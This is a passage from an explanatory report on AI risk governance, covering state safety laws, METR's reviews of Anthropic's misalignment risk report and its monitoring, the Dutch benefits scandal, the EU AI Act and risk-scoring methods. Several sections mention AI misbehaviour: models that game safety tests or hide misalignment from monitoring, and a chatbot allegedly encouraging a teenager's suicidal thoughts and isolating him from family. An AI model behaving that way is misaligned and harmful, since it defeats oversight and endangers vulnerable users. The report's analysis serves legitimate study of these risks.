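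SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, if their work involves assessing or managing such risks, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity may deter them more.

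Both laws deal with catastrophes and the few companies whose models might cause them, so they would not have helped the people whom Michigan's benefits software wrongly accused of fraud.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can test a company's claims without relying on its character, if they see enough evidence. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic assessed the danger from *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit several kinds of harm. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026.

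METR published its assessment of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

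METR read an internal version of the report with examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have reached this conclusion. The reviewers still judged the risk low because they relied mostly on the models' limited abilities. As models improve, that judgment will depend more on monitoring, so the missing examples are relevant to how long the risk can be rated low.

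The reviewers depended on Anthropic too. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they could judge the company's argument better than the facts behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor points after Anthropic's feedback.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell how much each counted. METR was free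 to publish its main conclusions about risk and describe where redactions mattered, so the public got a better-informed verdict but saw less of the evidence for it.

One difference between the two versions of the August report became public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, many readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean well below 1.97.

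Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when a risk needs more attention. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such close ties to a client would generally have to step aside.

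METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which counts against the suspicion that it is too friendly to the company. In May 2026, METR had already found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of automated research (METR, 2026). Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish criticism but can't give Anthropic orders the way a bank supervisor can give orders to a bank.

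### Resignations and replies

Employees see things that reviewers don't, and some of them left in the autumn of 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In response, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10% but judged current models low-risk.

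By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

Giving up a job at a leading AI company is expensive, so these people probably meant what they said. But people who stayed may have seen the same things and disagreed, and no one can check claims like "broken" or "not acting responsibly". Robinson's criticism bears more directly on integrity because his job was to tell the public about safety.

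Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blames competition more than any one company, arguing that it pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety. If this is right, replacing the managers would not help much, because their successors would face the same pressure.

In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record at greater length in reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both sides. Calvin's complaints included a new version of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. He also cited a letter to Congress that blamed the security incidents on misconfiguration,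 a claim Anthropic later walked back. Amodei listed choices that had cost the company money, such as supporting SB 53, filtering out biological weapons requests very strictly, delaying a powerful model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better, but defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility.

The costly choices are evidence of Anthropic's integrity, since a company that cared only about profit would have avoided most of them. The policy change is evidence against it. Anthropic announced the change openly, so it was not a lie. But a promise to stop is useful mainly because others can rely on it when stopping becomes expensive, and they can't if the company may withdraw it at that point.

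### Can a regulator judge character?

A sceptic could say that considering a developer's transparency and integrity is a distraction, because nobody can measure character, companies change when their managers do, and large firms are good at producing impressive paperwork. On this view, a regulator that tests only the product treats all developers alike and doesn't have to guess at their motives.

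Testing the product works well when good tests exist. A benefits agency can run a fraud detector on claims that investigators have already checked, and learn its error rate even if the vendor is dishonest. Testing works much less well for the risk that an advanced model escapes human control. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. A model may also do well on a safety test because it learned to game the test in training. A regulator then has little choice but to rely partly on the developer's account. Testing the product once also doesn't show what the developer will do after the next update, or when a customer reports a fault.

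Regulators can judge a company by its conduct instead of guessing at its motives. They can check whether it reported an incident on time, published unfavourable results and kept a promise after it became expensive. But counting admitted failures would be a mistake, because a company that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. A good record is also no substitute for testing the product when a test is available, since an honest company can still build a bad fraud detector.

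### Who pays for the harm

Developers have less reason to be careful if somebody else is held liable for their mistakes. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that UK law gives large technology companies far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent a harm to be responsible for it, and calls for an AI bill and a new regulator with strong sanctions.

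Suppose a fault in a hiring system does £50,000 of harm at each of 100 employers, or £5 million in total, and the provider could fix it for £1 million. If the provider is liable for the harm, it saves money by fixing the fault. If each employer is liable for its own share, the provider loses nothing by leaving the fault alone, and no employer would pay £1 million to avoid a £50,000 loss. The employers could in theory split the cost of the fix or buy from a more careful provider, but only if they knew about the fault.

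Making the provider pay for everything would create the opposite problem. A police department that sets its face-matching threshold at 80% against the provider's advice has caused some of the resulting errors itself, and it would have less reason to be careful if the provider paid for them. It makes more sense for each party to be liable for what it controls. The provider would be liable for defects in the system and misleading claims about it, and the deployer for using it in ways it was clearly warned against.

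## The vulnerability of the people affected

The same mistake can harm vulnerable people more than others, and for some of them compensation comes too late. One family may be able to fix a wrongly stopped payment with an afternoon on the phone, while another may lose its home. Theorists disagree about who counts as vulnerable, and the answer affects whom the law protects.

### Three accounts of vulnerability

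Consider a well-paid lawyer of 45 whose husband died last month. She is healthy and has savings. Every night she talks to a companion chatbot, a program designed to act like a friend or partner.

*Vulnerability in practice* says the traditional approach in research ethics treats vulnerability as inherent in certain people or groups, who then get special protection. Typical lists include children, prisoners and people with cognitive disabilities. The lawyer doesn't fit any category on these lists, so she isn't vulnerable under this approach.

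The bioethicist Florencia Luna objects that such a list labels a group as vulnerable whatever its circumstances. She proposes *layers* of vulnerability that depend on the situation. The lawyer's grief is one layer, and a chatbot that acts hurt when she logs off adds another. Luna adds that a layer may have no effect until something triggers it, and that one layer can set off others. A message from the app on the couple's wedding anniversary might be a trigger. If the lawyer then talks to the chatbot until dawn, she may start missing work and lose touch with the colleagues who would have noticed that something was wrong.

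In *The Vulnerable Subject*, the legal theorist Martha Fineman (2008) describes vulnerability as "universal and constant, inherent in the human condition". In *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality*, Fineman (2017) adds that it takes different forms in different people. On this view, the lawyer is vulnerable because everyone is, and what matters is how well institutions support her. For example, her employer might give her leave, and consumer law might stop any app from exploiting grief.

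Luna's account describes the lawyer best, but it is hard to turn into a rule. A provider that had to treat grieving users differently would first have to detect their grief, and it could use the same information to sell them things. A rule that protects every user, as Fineman's account suggests, avoids this problem, but it doesn't help an inspector decide which five of 50 applications to check. Lists can include traits that are easy to verify, such as age. They are probably good enough for deciding where to look first, as long as nobody concludes that people who aren't on them are safe.

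### How vulnerability leads to harm

A system may make more mistakes about some people than others, and its average accuracy can hide the difference. Suppose an automated benefits phone line understands 76% of callers with a strong regional accent and 96% of everyone else. If one caller in 20 has the accent, the line understands 95% of callers overall, even though it misunderstands those with the accent six times as often as the others.

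Some people are easier to influence than others, so an offer that most adults would ignore can lead a child into danger. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of an AI toy that offers children digital rewards for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects.

People also differ in how much the result affects them. A refused phone contract is a nuisance for most customers. A parent who loses childcare benefit may have to stop working to look after the children and then be unable to pay the rent.

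Others can't opt out. In England and Wales, software called the Digital Categorisation Service recommends a prisoner's initial security category, which a member of staff confirms or overrides, according to evidence the charity Prison Reform Trust (2025) gave to Parliament. Unlike a bank customer who distrusts the bank's software, a prisoner can't switch to another provider.

Some people have few means to contest a result or recover from it. The Prison Reform Trust describes staff copying wrong information from one assessment of a prisoner into the next. This makes the original error hard to trace and correct, and the error can affect him throughout his sentence.

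These mechanisms need different remedies. More recordings of regional accents might fix the phone line, but better software won't help a prisoner whose file contains a false allegation.

### Prisoners and minorities in the UK

The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the risks of AI are particularly acute for groups that are already disadvantaged, such as Black and minority ethnic people. Witnesses told the committee that AI profiling of prisoners disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, but the committee did not measure the effect itself.

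The Prison Reform Trust's evidence shows how hard it is to find the cause of a disparity. Minority ethnic and Muslim men are over-represented in English and Welsh prisons, and even more so in the higher security categories. When the prison service tested the categorisation software, this disparity grew slightly. After considering factors such as which prisons took part, the service found that the software did not appear to be responsible, but the software didn't reduce the disparity either.

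The charity asks whether the bias enters earlier, through intelligence reports that these men can't effectively challenge. If so, the software could pass on an existing bias without adding to it, and comparing results from before and after its introduction would not reveal the bias. Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* reports that the legal scholars Melissa Hamilton and Pamela Ugwudike have a similar worry about police data in a system that predicts reoffending.

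Another tool estimates how many violent incidents a prisoner will be involved in over the next year. It supports about 133,000 decisions a year on security categories, so even a small bias could affect many prisoners. The government says it checked this tool thoroughly for bias, but the Prison Reform Trust notes that the public record includes neither the analysis nor its results.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), calls for prior approval of systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and for bans on some uses, possibly including inappropriate profiling. UK law has no equivalent bans, although public bodies already use AI to look for benefit fraud, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). Using AI for this purpose went badly in the Netherlands.

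### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authorities used a risk classification model to choose which benefit claims to check. Every month, before paying housing and childcare benefits, they ran new and changed claims through the model. Staff then examined the claims with the highest risk scores by hand, and those claimants had to wait for their money.

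One of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and not being Dutch raised the score. The state secretary for finance explained in a letter to parliament that nationality alone could never get a claim selected (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). It could still decide a close case. Suppose the cut-off is 100 points, and a claimant gets 40 for being single, 35 for a low income and 30 for not being Dutch. Of two single parents with the same low income, the Dutch parent scores 75 and the foreign parent 105, so staff check only the foreign parent. Such cases may have been a minority, because according to the letter, most of the people selected would probably have stayed in the top group if one characteristic had been different.

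Between 2014 and 2019, staff checked about 79,000 people the model had selected. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among them. Not all 79,000 suffered an injustice, and some claimed only housing benefit.

A human decided every case, but according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, staff received only the claimant's citizen service number and were not told why the model had picked the case. This made it harder for staff to discriminate themselves, but it also kept them from noticing that nationality had contributed to the model's choice.

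Under the rules, staff could stop a family's childcare benefit and demand back what it had already received because a document was missing or the parents had not paid a small part of their own contribution. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the tax authorities had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of finding them. This gave the authorities a reason to take money whether or not the accusation was correct. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

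The Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Many had made only a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, and had to repay large sums at once. Families fell into debt and some lost their homes. Amnesty International also reports unemployment, mental illness and divorces. The scandal became public in 2018, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

The model was only one cause of the harm, as Amnesty International acknowledges. If staff had picked claims to check at random, the same rules would still have ruined families, though different ones. The model directed the checks towards people who were more likely to be poor and to have no partner's income to fall back on.

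In 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found that the tax authorities had used nationality unlawfully in three ways, one of them in the model. The data protection authority called the model's use of nationality discriminatory and in 2021 decided to fine the finance minister. Amnesty International calls that use racial profiling.

Deleting the nationality question would not have solved the problem, because the model also used the age of a claimant's citizen service number, which an internal document described as a way to tell how long someone had been in the Netherlands. An input that stands in for a characteristic the system isn't supposed to use is called a *proxy*. The state secretary also admitted that officials had added the risk scores to other investigations, including some into terrorist financing, so a high score could affect a claimant outside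 the benefits office.

Such systems are still disputed. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risks discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

### The EU ban on exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans AI that exploits certain vulnerabilities. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the 2026 amendment to the Act did not roll back anything already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The ban applies only if a case meets four conditions.

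1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The ban therefore covers both providers and deployers.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability that results from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Age covers older people as well as everyone under 18. The third category includes people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities, and it can include temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt.
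3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour. The influence must be substantial, but nobody has to have intended it.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the exploitation to the changed behaviour and from there to the harm.

The Act doesn't define "significant harm". The European Commission suggests considering how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether small harms add up. Bruises or brief discomfort usually fall below the threshold. The threshold also depends on the victim, because a harm that is minor for most adults may be significant for a child. The Commission's examples of banned practices include using an algorithm to aim advertisements for predatory loans at desperate people in poor postcodes.

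The grieving lawyer does not meet the second condition. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it, and the same seems true of grief. A separate ban on manipulative techniques might protect her, but only if the chatbot appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require such impairment, because the people it covers are already less able to protect themselves.

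The Dutch model would probably not meet the third condition, because it discriminated against parents without changing what they did. The harm came from what officials did to them. The article therefore covers susceptibility to influence, and people who face more errors or can't contest a result need other rules to protect them. The Commission also says that accidental bias is not automatically exploitation, but that a provider may break the ban if it knows about unlawful discrimination and likely harm and does nothing. The guidelines are not binding, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* points out, and each case needs its own assessment.

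### Chatbots and minors

The Commission warns that chatbots that imitate human emotions can distort children's understanding of real relationships and lead them to form unhealthy attachments. Some of the best-known claims that this has happened come from lawsuits.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on one of them. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had also killed himself, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100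 times. ChatGPT could have done both in different conversations.

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 31% said talking to one was at least as satisfying as talking to friends. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) found that 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 93% said it had helped.

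Neither survey measured harm or benefit directly. Advice can feel helpful and still be bad. Even if heavy users were more distressed than others, distress might have led them to the chatbot. Surveys of this size would also miss rare but serious harm. If 15 million teenagers use companions and one in 100,000 comes to serious harm, that is 150 children, but a survey of 1,060 people would most likely include none of them.

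### The case against protective bans

In September 2026 the two largest US school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City announced a ban for elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

Protecting people by keeping them away from AI also keeps them from its benefits. Three randomised trials of AI tutors, all reported in 2026, suggest that a ban could deprive students of a large benefit, make little difference, or even help them. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind's report on Google's own product, found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of the Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than a typical year's progress, and would move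 an average student ahead of about 60% of the class.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low) tested the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues) compared sections of the same course at a US university, in a trial with 30 instructors. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to put an average student behind about 64% of the class.

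The university students did worse with these tutors than the schoolchildren, so age would have been a poor guide to who needed protection. The teachers' involvement in Sierra Leone may have mattered more than age, but the trials differed in too many ways to be sure. The stronger students there gained most, so even a tutor that works can leave weaker students further behind. The trials measured learning, so they don't show whether students will become attached to a chatbot.

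Protecting adults also risks paternalism. The grieving lawyer may know that her chatbot is a machine and still find it comforting. Cutting off her access for her own good would treat her as unable to run her own life.

Labelling people as vulnerable can harm them. "Vulnerability is not a description; it is a decision", writes Aijazi, a lecturer in disasters and climate change, who argues that whoever applies the label exercises power over the people it describes. For example, one official purpose of the Dutch model was to protect claimants from making mistakes, but it exposed the people it singled out to rules that punished small mistakes severely.

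These objections are strongest against rules that limit what vulnerable people may use. Article 5(1)(b) mostly avoids them because it forbids exploitation and leaves ordinary AI toys, games and assistive robots legal. A child loses nothing valuable when a toy stops rewarding her for climbing the shelves. A general school ban needs better evidence because it can take away a useful AI tutor along with a harmful AI companion.

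Adults routinely make decisions for young children, which makes New York's ban easier to defend than the Los Angeles moratorium. The moratorium also covers 17-year-olds, who will soon be free to use any chatbot and may by then have had no practice using one with a teacher's help.

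## How the factors combine into a level of risk

A reliable system can come from an evasive developer and serve people who are easily harmed. Its reliability lowers the risk while the other two factors raise it, so anyone deciding whether to use the system needs a rule for combining them into one level of risk. The choice of rule can change the result even when everyone agrees on the facts.

### Adding, multiplying and gates

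Suppose a charity wants to offer a chatbot to tenants facing eviction. The charity tests the chatbot on 500 old cases, and it gets nearly all of them right. The developer won't say how it built the model or when it will change it. The tenants have little money, and they could lose their homes if the chatbot gives them a wrong deadline. The charity scores each factor from 0 (no concern) to 10 (as bad as possible), giving 1 for unreliability, 8 for the developer and 9 for vulnerability. A second, unrelated chatbot scores 5 on all three.

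| Rule | Eviction chatbot (1, 8, 9) | Second chatbot (5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Add the scores (maximum 30) | 18 | 15 |
| Multiply the scores (maximum 1,000) | 72 | 125 |
| Gate: reject any application with a score of 7 or more | Rejected | Accepted |

The eviction chatbot is riskier than the second chatbot if the charity adds the scores, but safer if it multiplies them. Suppose the charity divides the scale into four equal bands: low, moderate, high and very high. The eviction chatbot's sum is 60% of the maximum, which is high. Its product is only 7% of the maximum, but equal bands don't suit products, since even the middling second chatbot gets 12.5%. Taking the cube root puts the product back on the ten-point scale, where the eviction chatbot gets 4.2, or moderate. The charity could therefore call the same application high-risk, call it moderate-risk or refuse it outright.

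Multiplying scores makes sense when every factor must be present for harm to occur, as with hazard, exposure and vulnerability. But it also assumes that a score of 8 is twice as bad as a 4, which is hard to justify under most scoring guides. The developer's evasiveness fits the formula badly, because a secretive company can sell an excellent chatbot. Evasiveness mainly makes the reliability score less trustworthy. If the developer swaps the model overnight and unreliability goes from 1 to 6, the sum of the scores rises from 18 to 23, but the product rises from 72 to 432. The charity would do better to score how reliable the chatbot would still be after an unannounced update.

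A gate suits conditions that nothing should offset, such as a legal ban. It is harsh near the cut-off, where a score of 6.9 passes and a 7 fails. A refusal may also leave the tenants with no advice. However, the developer can see what to fix. For example, a contract that requires notice of every update might bring the 8 down to a 5.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government adds the factors together. A department that wants software to make or support decisions about people must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score determines the safeguards. This requirement covers about 97 institutions, excluding the tax agency and the armed forces, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies even to software that only summarises a file for an officer, so a department can't avoid the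 assessment by having a person make the final decision. Software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, is exempt.

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, works as follows.

1. At the start of the design phase, the department answers 65 questions about risk. The points add up to the *raw impact score*, with a maximum of 169.
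2. It answers 41 questions about *mitigation*, meaning what it does to manage those risks, for up to 77 points.
3. If it gets at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result is the *current score*.
4. The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.
5. Before launch, the department completes the questionnaire again for the system it actually built, and publishes the result.

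The risk points come from six areas.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |

The impact questions cover rights, health, income and how long the effects last, among other things. One of the data questions is whether the system uses personal information.

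| Level | Impact | Current score | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% | The system may make it |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | The system may make it |
| III | High | 51–75% | A human must make it |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | A human must make it |

The last column comes from the rules that go with the questionnaire, the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. A 2024 draft of the changes, GCcollab's *Text changes to the Directive*, kept the human final decision and added that, at Levels III and IV, people review the system's outputs and can override them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still lists the final human decision among the directive's requirements, though the requirement does not guarantee that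 the person really decides.

Many systems stay well below those levels. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps with the employment insurance workload gives a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, based on an older version of the questionnaire. The department got no deduction, but the system was already at Level I without one.

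### What the 15% deduction does

Suppose a project has 98 of the 169 risk points, or 58%. That is Level III, so a human must make the final decision. If the department also has 62 of the 77 mitigation points, which is more than 80%, it may deduct 15% from the risk score. The score falls to 83.3 points, or 49.3%, which is Level II, so the software may make the decision without a human.

The same can happen to any project with a raw score between 51% and about 58.8%. With 61 mitigation points instead of 62, the department would get no deduction, and a human would still make the decisions. A single point, for example on a question about audit trails, can therefore determine whether a person decides thousands of cases.

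There is a reasonable case for a deduction, because good safeguards reduce risk and a department that gets no credit for them has less reason to adopt them early. The deduction is also limited, since no amount of mitigation can bring a project that scores 60% down to Level II.

But the measures that earn mitigation points don't have to address the risks that produced the raw score. A project may score high because its decisions are hard to reverse, then earn its deduction through data quality and privacy measures that leave them just as hard to reverse. The department can also earn the deduction without consulting anyone, because consultations are worth 10 points and the other mitigation measures are worth 67, or 87% of the maximum.

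Better data doesn't make anyone accountable for the result. Under a sounder rule, the deduction could reduce duties such as staff training, but the raw score would determine whether a human must decide.

The rule for missing answers is harder to defend. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it counts an unknown risk as a low one. If the 58% project loses 14 risk points because the vendor doesn't answer, its score drops to 84, or 49.7%, and it falls to Level II without any mitigation. A developer can therefore lower the official risk of its own product by withholding answers. The second assessment before launch gives the department a chance to get the missing answers, if the vendor will provide them.

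Adding up the points also means that severe harm alone does not place a system at a high level. A system with every available point for impact and for the decision itself, and none in the other four areas, would score 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. The 2023 directive describes the impacts of Level IV decisions as often "irreversible and perpetual", which would fit this system much better. A real project would get some points in the other areas, but it would need 27 more to reach Level III.

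### Gates in a bank

In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) propose gates for deciding whether to automate a job. They work at an AI lab of the bank Santander, but their protocol is not the bank's official policy. To pass the first gate, automation must bring a net benefit of at least 15%, normally in cost savings; otherwise, people keep the job. Four risk gates follow, each scored from 0 to 1, and a job fails a gate if it scores 0.70 or more.

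- *Tacit knowledge*: would the organisation lose judgement that nobody has written down? If so, a human keeps the job.
- *Resilience*: would it lose its ability to cope when the software fails? Again, a human keeps the job.
- *Regulation*: might the law require human oversight, now or later? If so, the AI does the work and a human supervises.
- *Trust*: do customers or staff expect a person? If so, the AI assists and a human decides.

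A job that passes every gate must also meet a stricter limit of 0.60 on the weighted average of its four risk scores. A job that scores 0.65 on all four passes the gates but exceeds this limit, even though each risk is only moderate.

Coaching managers, one of the worked examples, scores 0.08 for tacit knowledge, 0.32 for resilience, 0.07 for regulation and 0.83 for trust. The weighted average would be only 0.25, so a purely additive rule would automate the coaching, but the trust gate keeps the decisions with a human.

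Because the protocol stops at the first gate a job fails, an additional risk can reduce the human's role. If a job fails only the trust gate, a human makes the decision. If it also fails the regulation gate, which comes earlier, the AI does the work and a human only supervises. Checking every gate and applying the strictest outcome would fix this.

The protocol also checks whole processes, since a series of individually harmless approvals can leave nobody who knows how to do the work by hand. It gives a warning when automated tasks account for 80% of the working time and no regulation requires a human at any step.

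Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that experts at the lab chose the numbers, that the example scores are illustrative, and that a comparison with past automation decisions has no results yet. They also acknowledge that an organisation could adjust the settings to justify cost-cutting it already wanted. Another problem is that the protocol mainly measures risks to the organisation, so harm to the tenants in the eviction example would count largely through the fines or bad publicity it might bring.

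### Scenarios in place of points

In Novelli and colleagues' scenario method, hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response each have their own drivers, which can add up, reinforce one another or trigger one another.

In one possible scenario, an update leaves the eviction chatbot with an outdated deadline for contesting an eviction. In the month before anyone notices, 400 tenants ask about deadlines and 10% of them, or 40, get the wrong date (hazard and exposure). Half of those 40 have no one else to ask and rely on the answer (vulnerability). The charity phones its clients before each deadline and reaches three-quarters of these 20 in time (response). Five tenants miss their deadline, compared with 20 if the charity had not phoned.

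This method also uses multiplication, but the charity could check what each number measures. It also helps the charity see where to intervene, since phoning every client would prevent all five missed deadlines. A vulnerability score of 9 doesn't identify a remedy. A response can also make matters worse. If the charity shuts down the chatbot after the first mistake, all 400 tenants lose their advice.

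The next step is a proportionality test, an idea from constitutional law, which weighs the values the system puts at risk against those it serves. Five missed deadlines might be acceptable if the chatbot helped 100 other tenants keep their homes, but might not be if a leaflet would have worked as well.

Scenarios take time to write and depend on the writer's imagination. With a questionnaire, every department has to answer a question about reversibility, while a scenario writer may forget to consider it. A regulator with thousands of applications to sort could use a crude method first and reserve scenarios for the applications near a boundary between risk levels.

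### Harm and dependence

In work for a German consumer federation in 2019, the computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig proposed a matrix that sorts applications into five classes along two dimensions. The first is how much harm a wrong decision could do to individuals and to society. The second is how dependent people are on that decision, which is greater if they can't switch to another provider or challenge the result. More harm and dependence put an application in a higher class. The lowest class requires no routine checks, the middle classes require increasing transparency, and the highest bans automated decisions.

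The second dimension accounts for whether people have an alternative, which an error rate doesn't measure. Krafft and Zweig's approach would put a credit score that every lender uses in a higher risk class than the same software at a single lender, because a rejected applicant couldn't apply to a lender that doesn't use it.

The German government's Data Ethics Commission also proposed five levels in 2019. It drew them as a pyramid because it expected most applications to be harmless.

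| Level | Potential for harm | What the Commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Measures such as transparency duties and checks after launch |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Further measures, such as approval before launch |
| 4 | Serious | Further measures, such as a live connection for continuous official oversight |
| 5 | Untenable | Full or partial ban |

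The pyramid is clearer about what should happen at each level than about how to place an application there. Canada's questionnaire has a formula for placement but no level of banned uses like the pyramid's level 5, so even a project with the maximum score of 169 can go ahead if it meets the duties. The AI Act also has a top level of banned uses, but its placement of applications is based mainly on lists.

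### Louis Cox's objection to risk matrices

A standard risk matrix is a table that rates each combination of probability and severity. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Louis Cox, 2008) showed that such tables can rank risks in the wrong order.

A simple risk matrix can have two rows and two columns. For example, an agency that expects software faults to cost up to £100,000 each might call a probability low if it is under 50% and a cost low if it is under £50,000. A fault is then low-risk if both are low, medium-risk if one is high and high-risk if both are.

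| Fault | Probability | Cost | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | £40,000 | £16,000 | Low |
| B | 60% | £5,000 | £3,000 | Medium |

The agency would fix fault B first, although fault A has more than five times the expected loss. Cox gives a case in which this happens every time. If probability and severity both run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, every risk rated low is larger than every risk rated medium, so choosing at random would be better than following the matrix. Cox's case is extreme, but frequent faults are often mild and severe ones rare, partly because organisations quickly fix faults that are both frequent and severe.

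A single rating can also cover very different risks. A 1% chance of losing £1,000 and a 49% chance of losing £49,000 are both rated low in this table, though the expected loss from the second is about 2,400 times that from the first. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. More rows and columns help, but they require finer estimates, which an agency often doesn't have.

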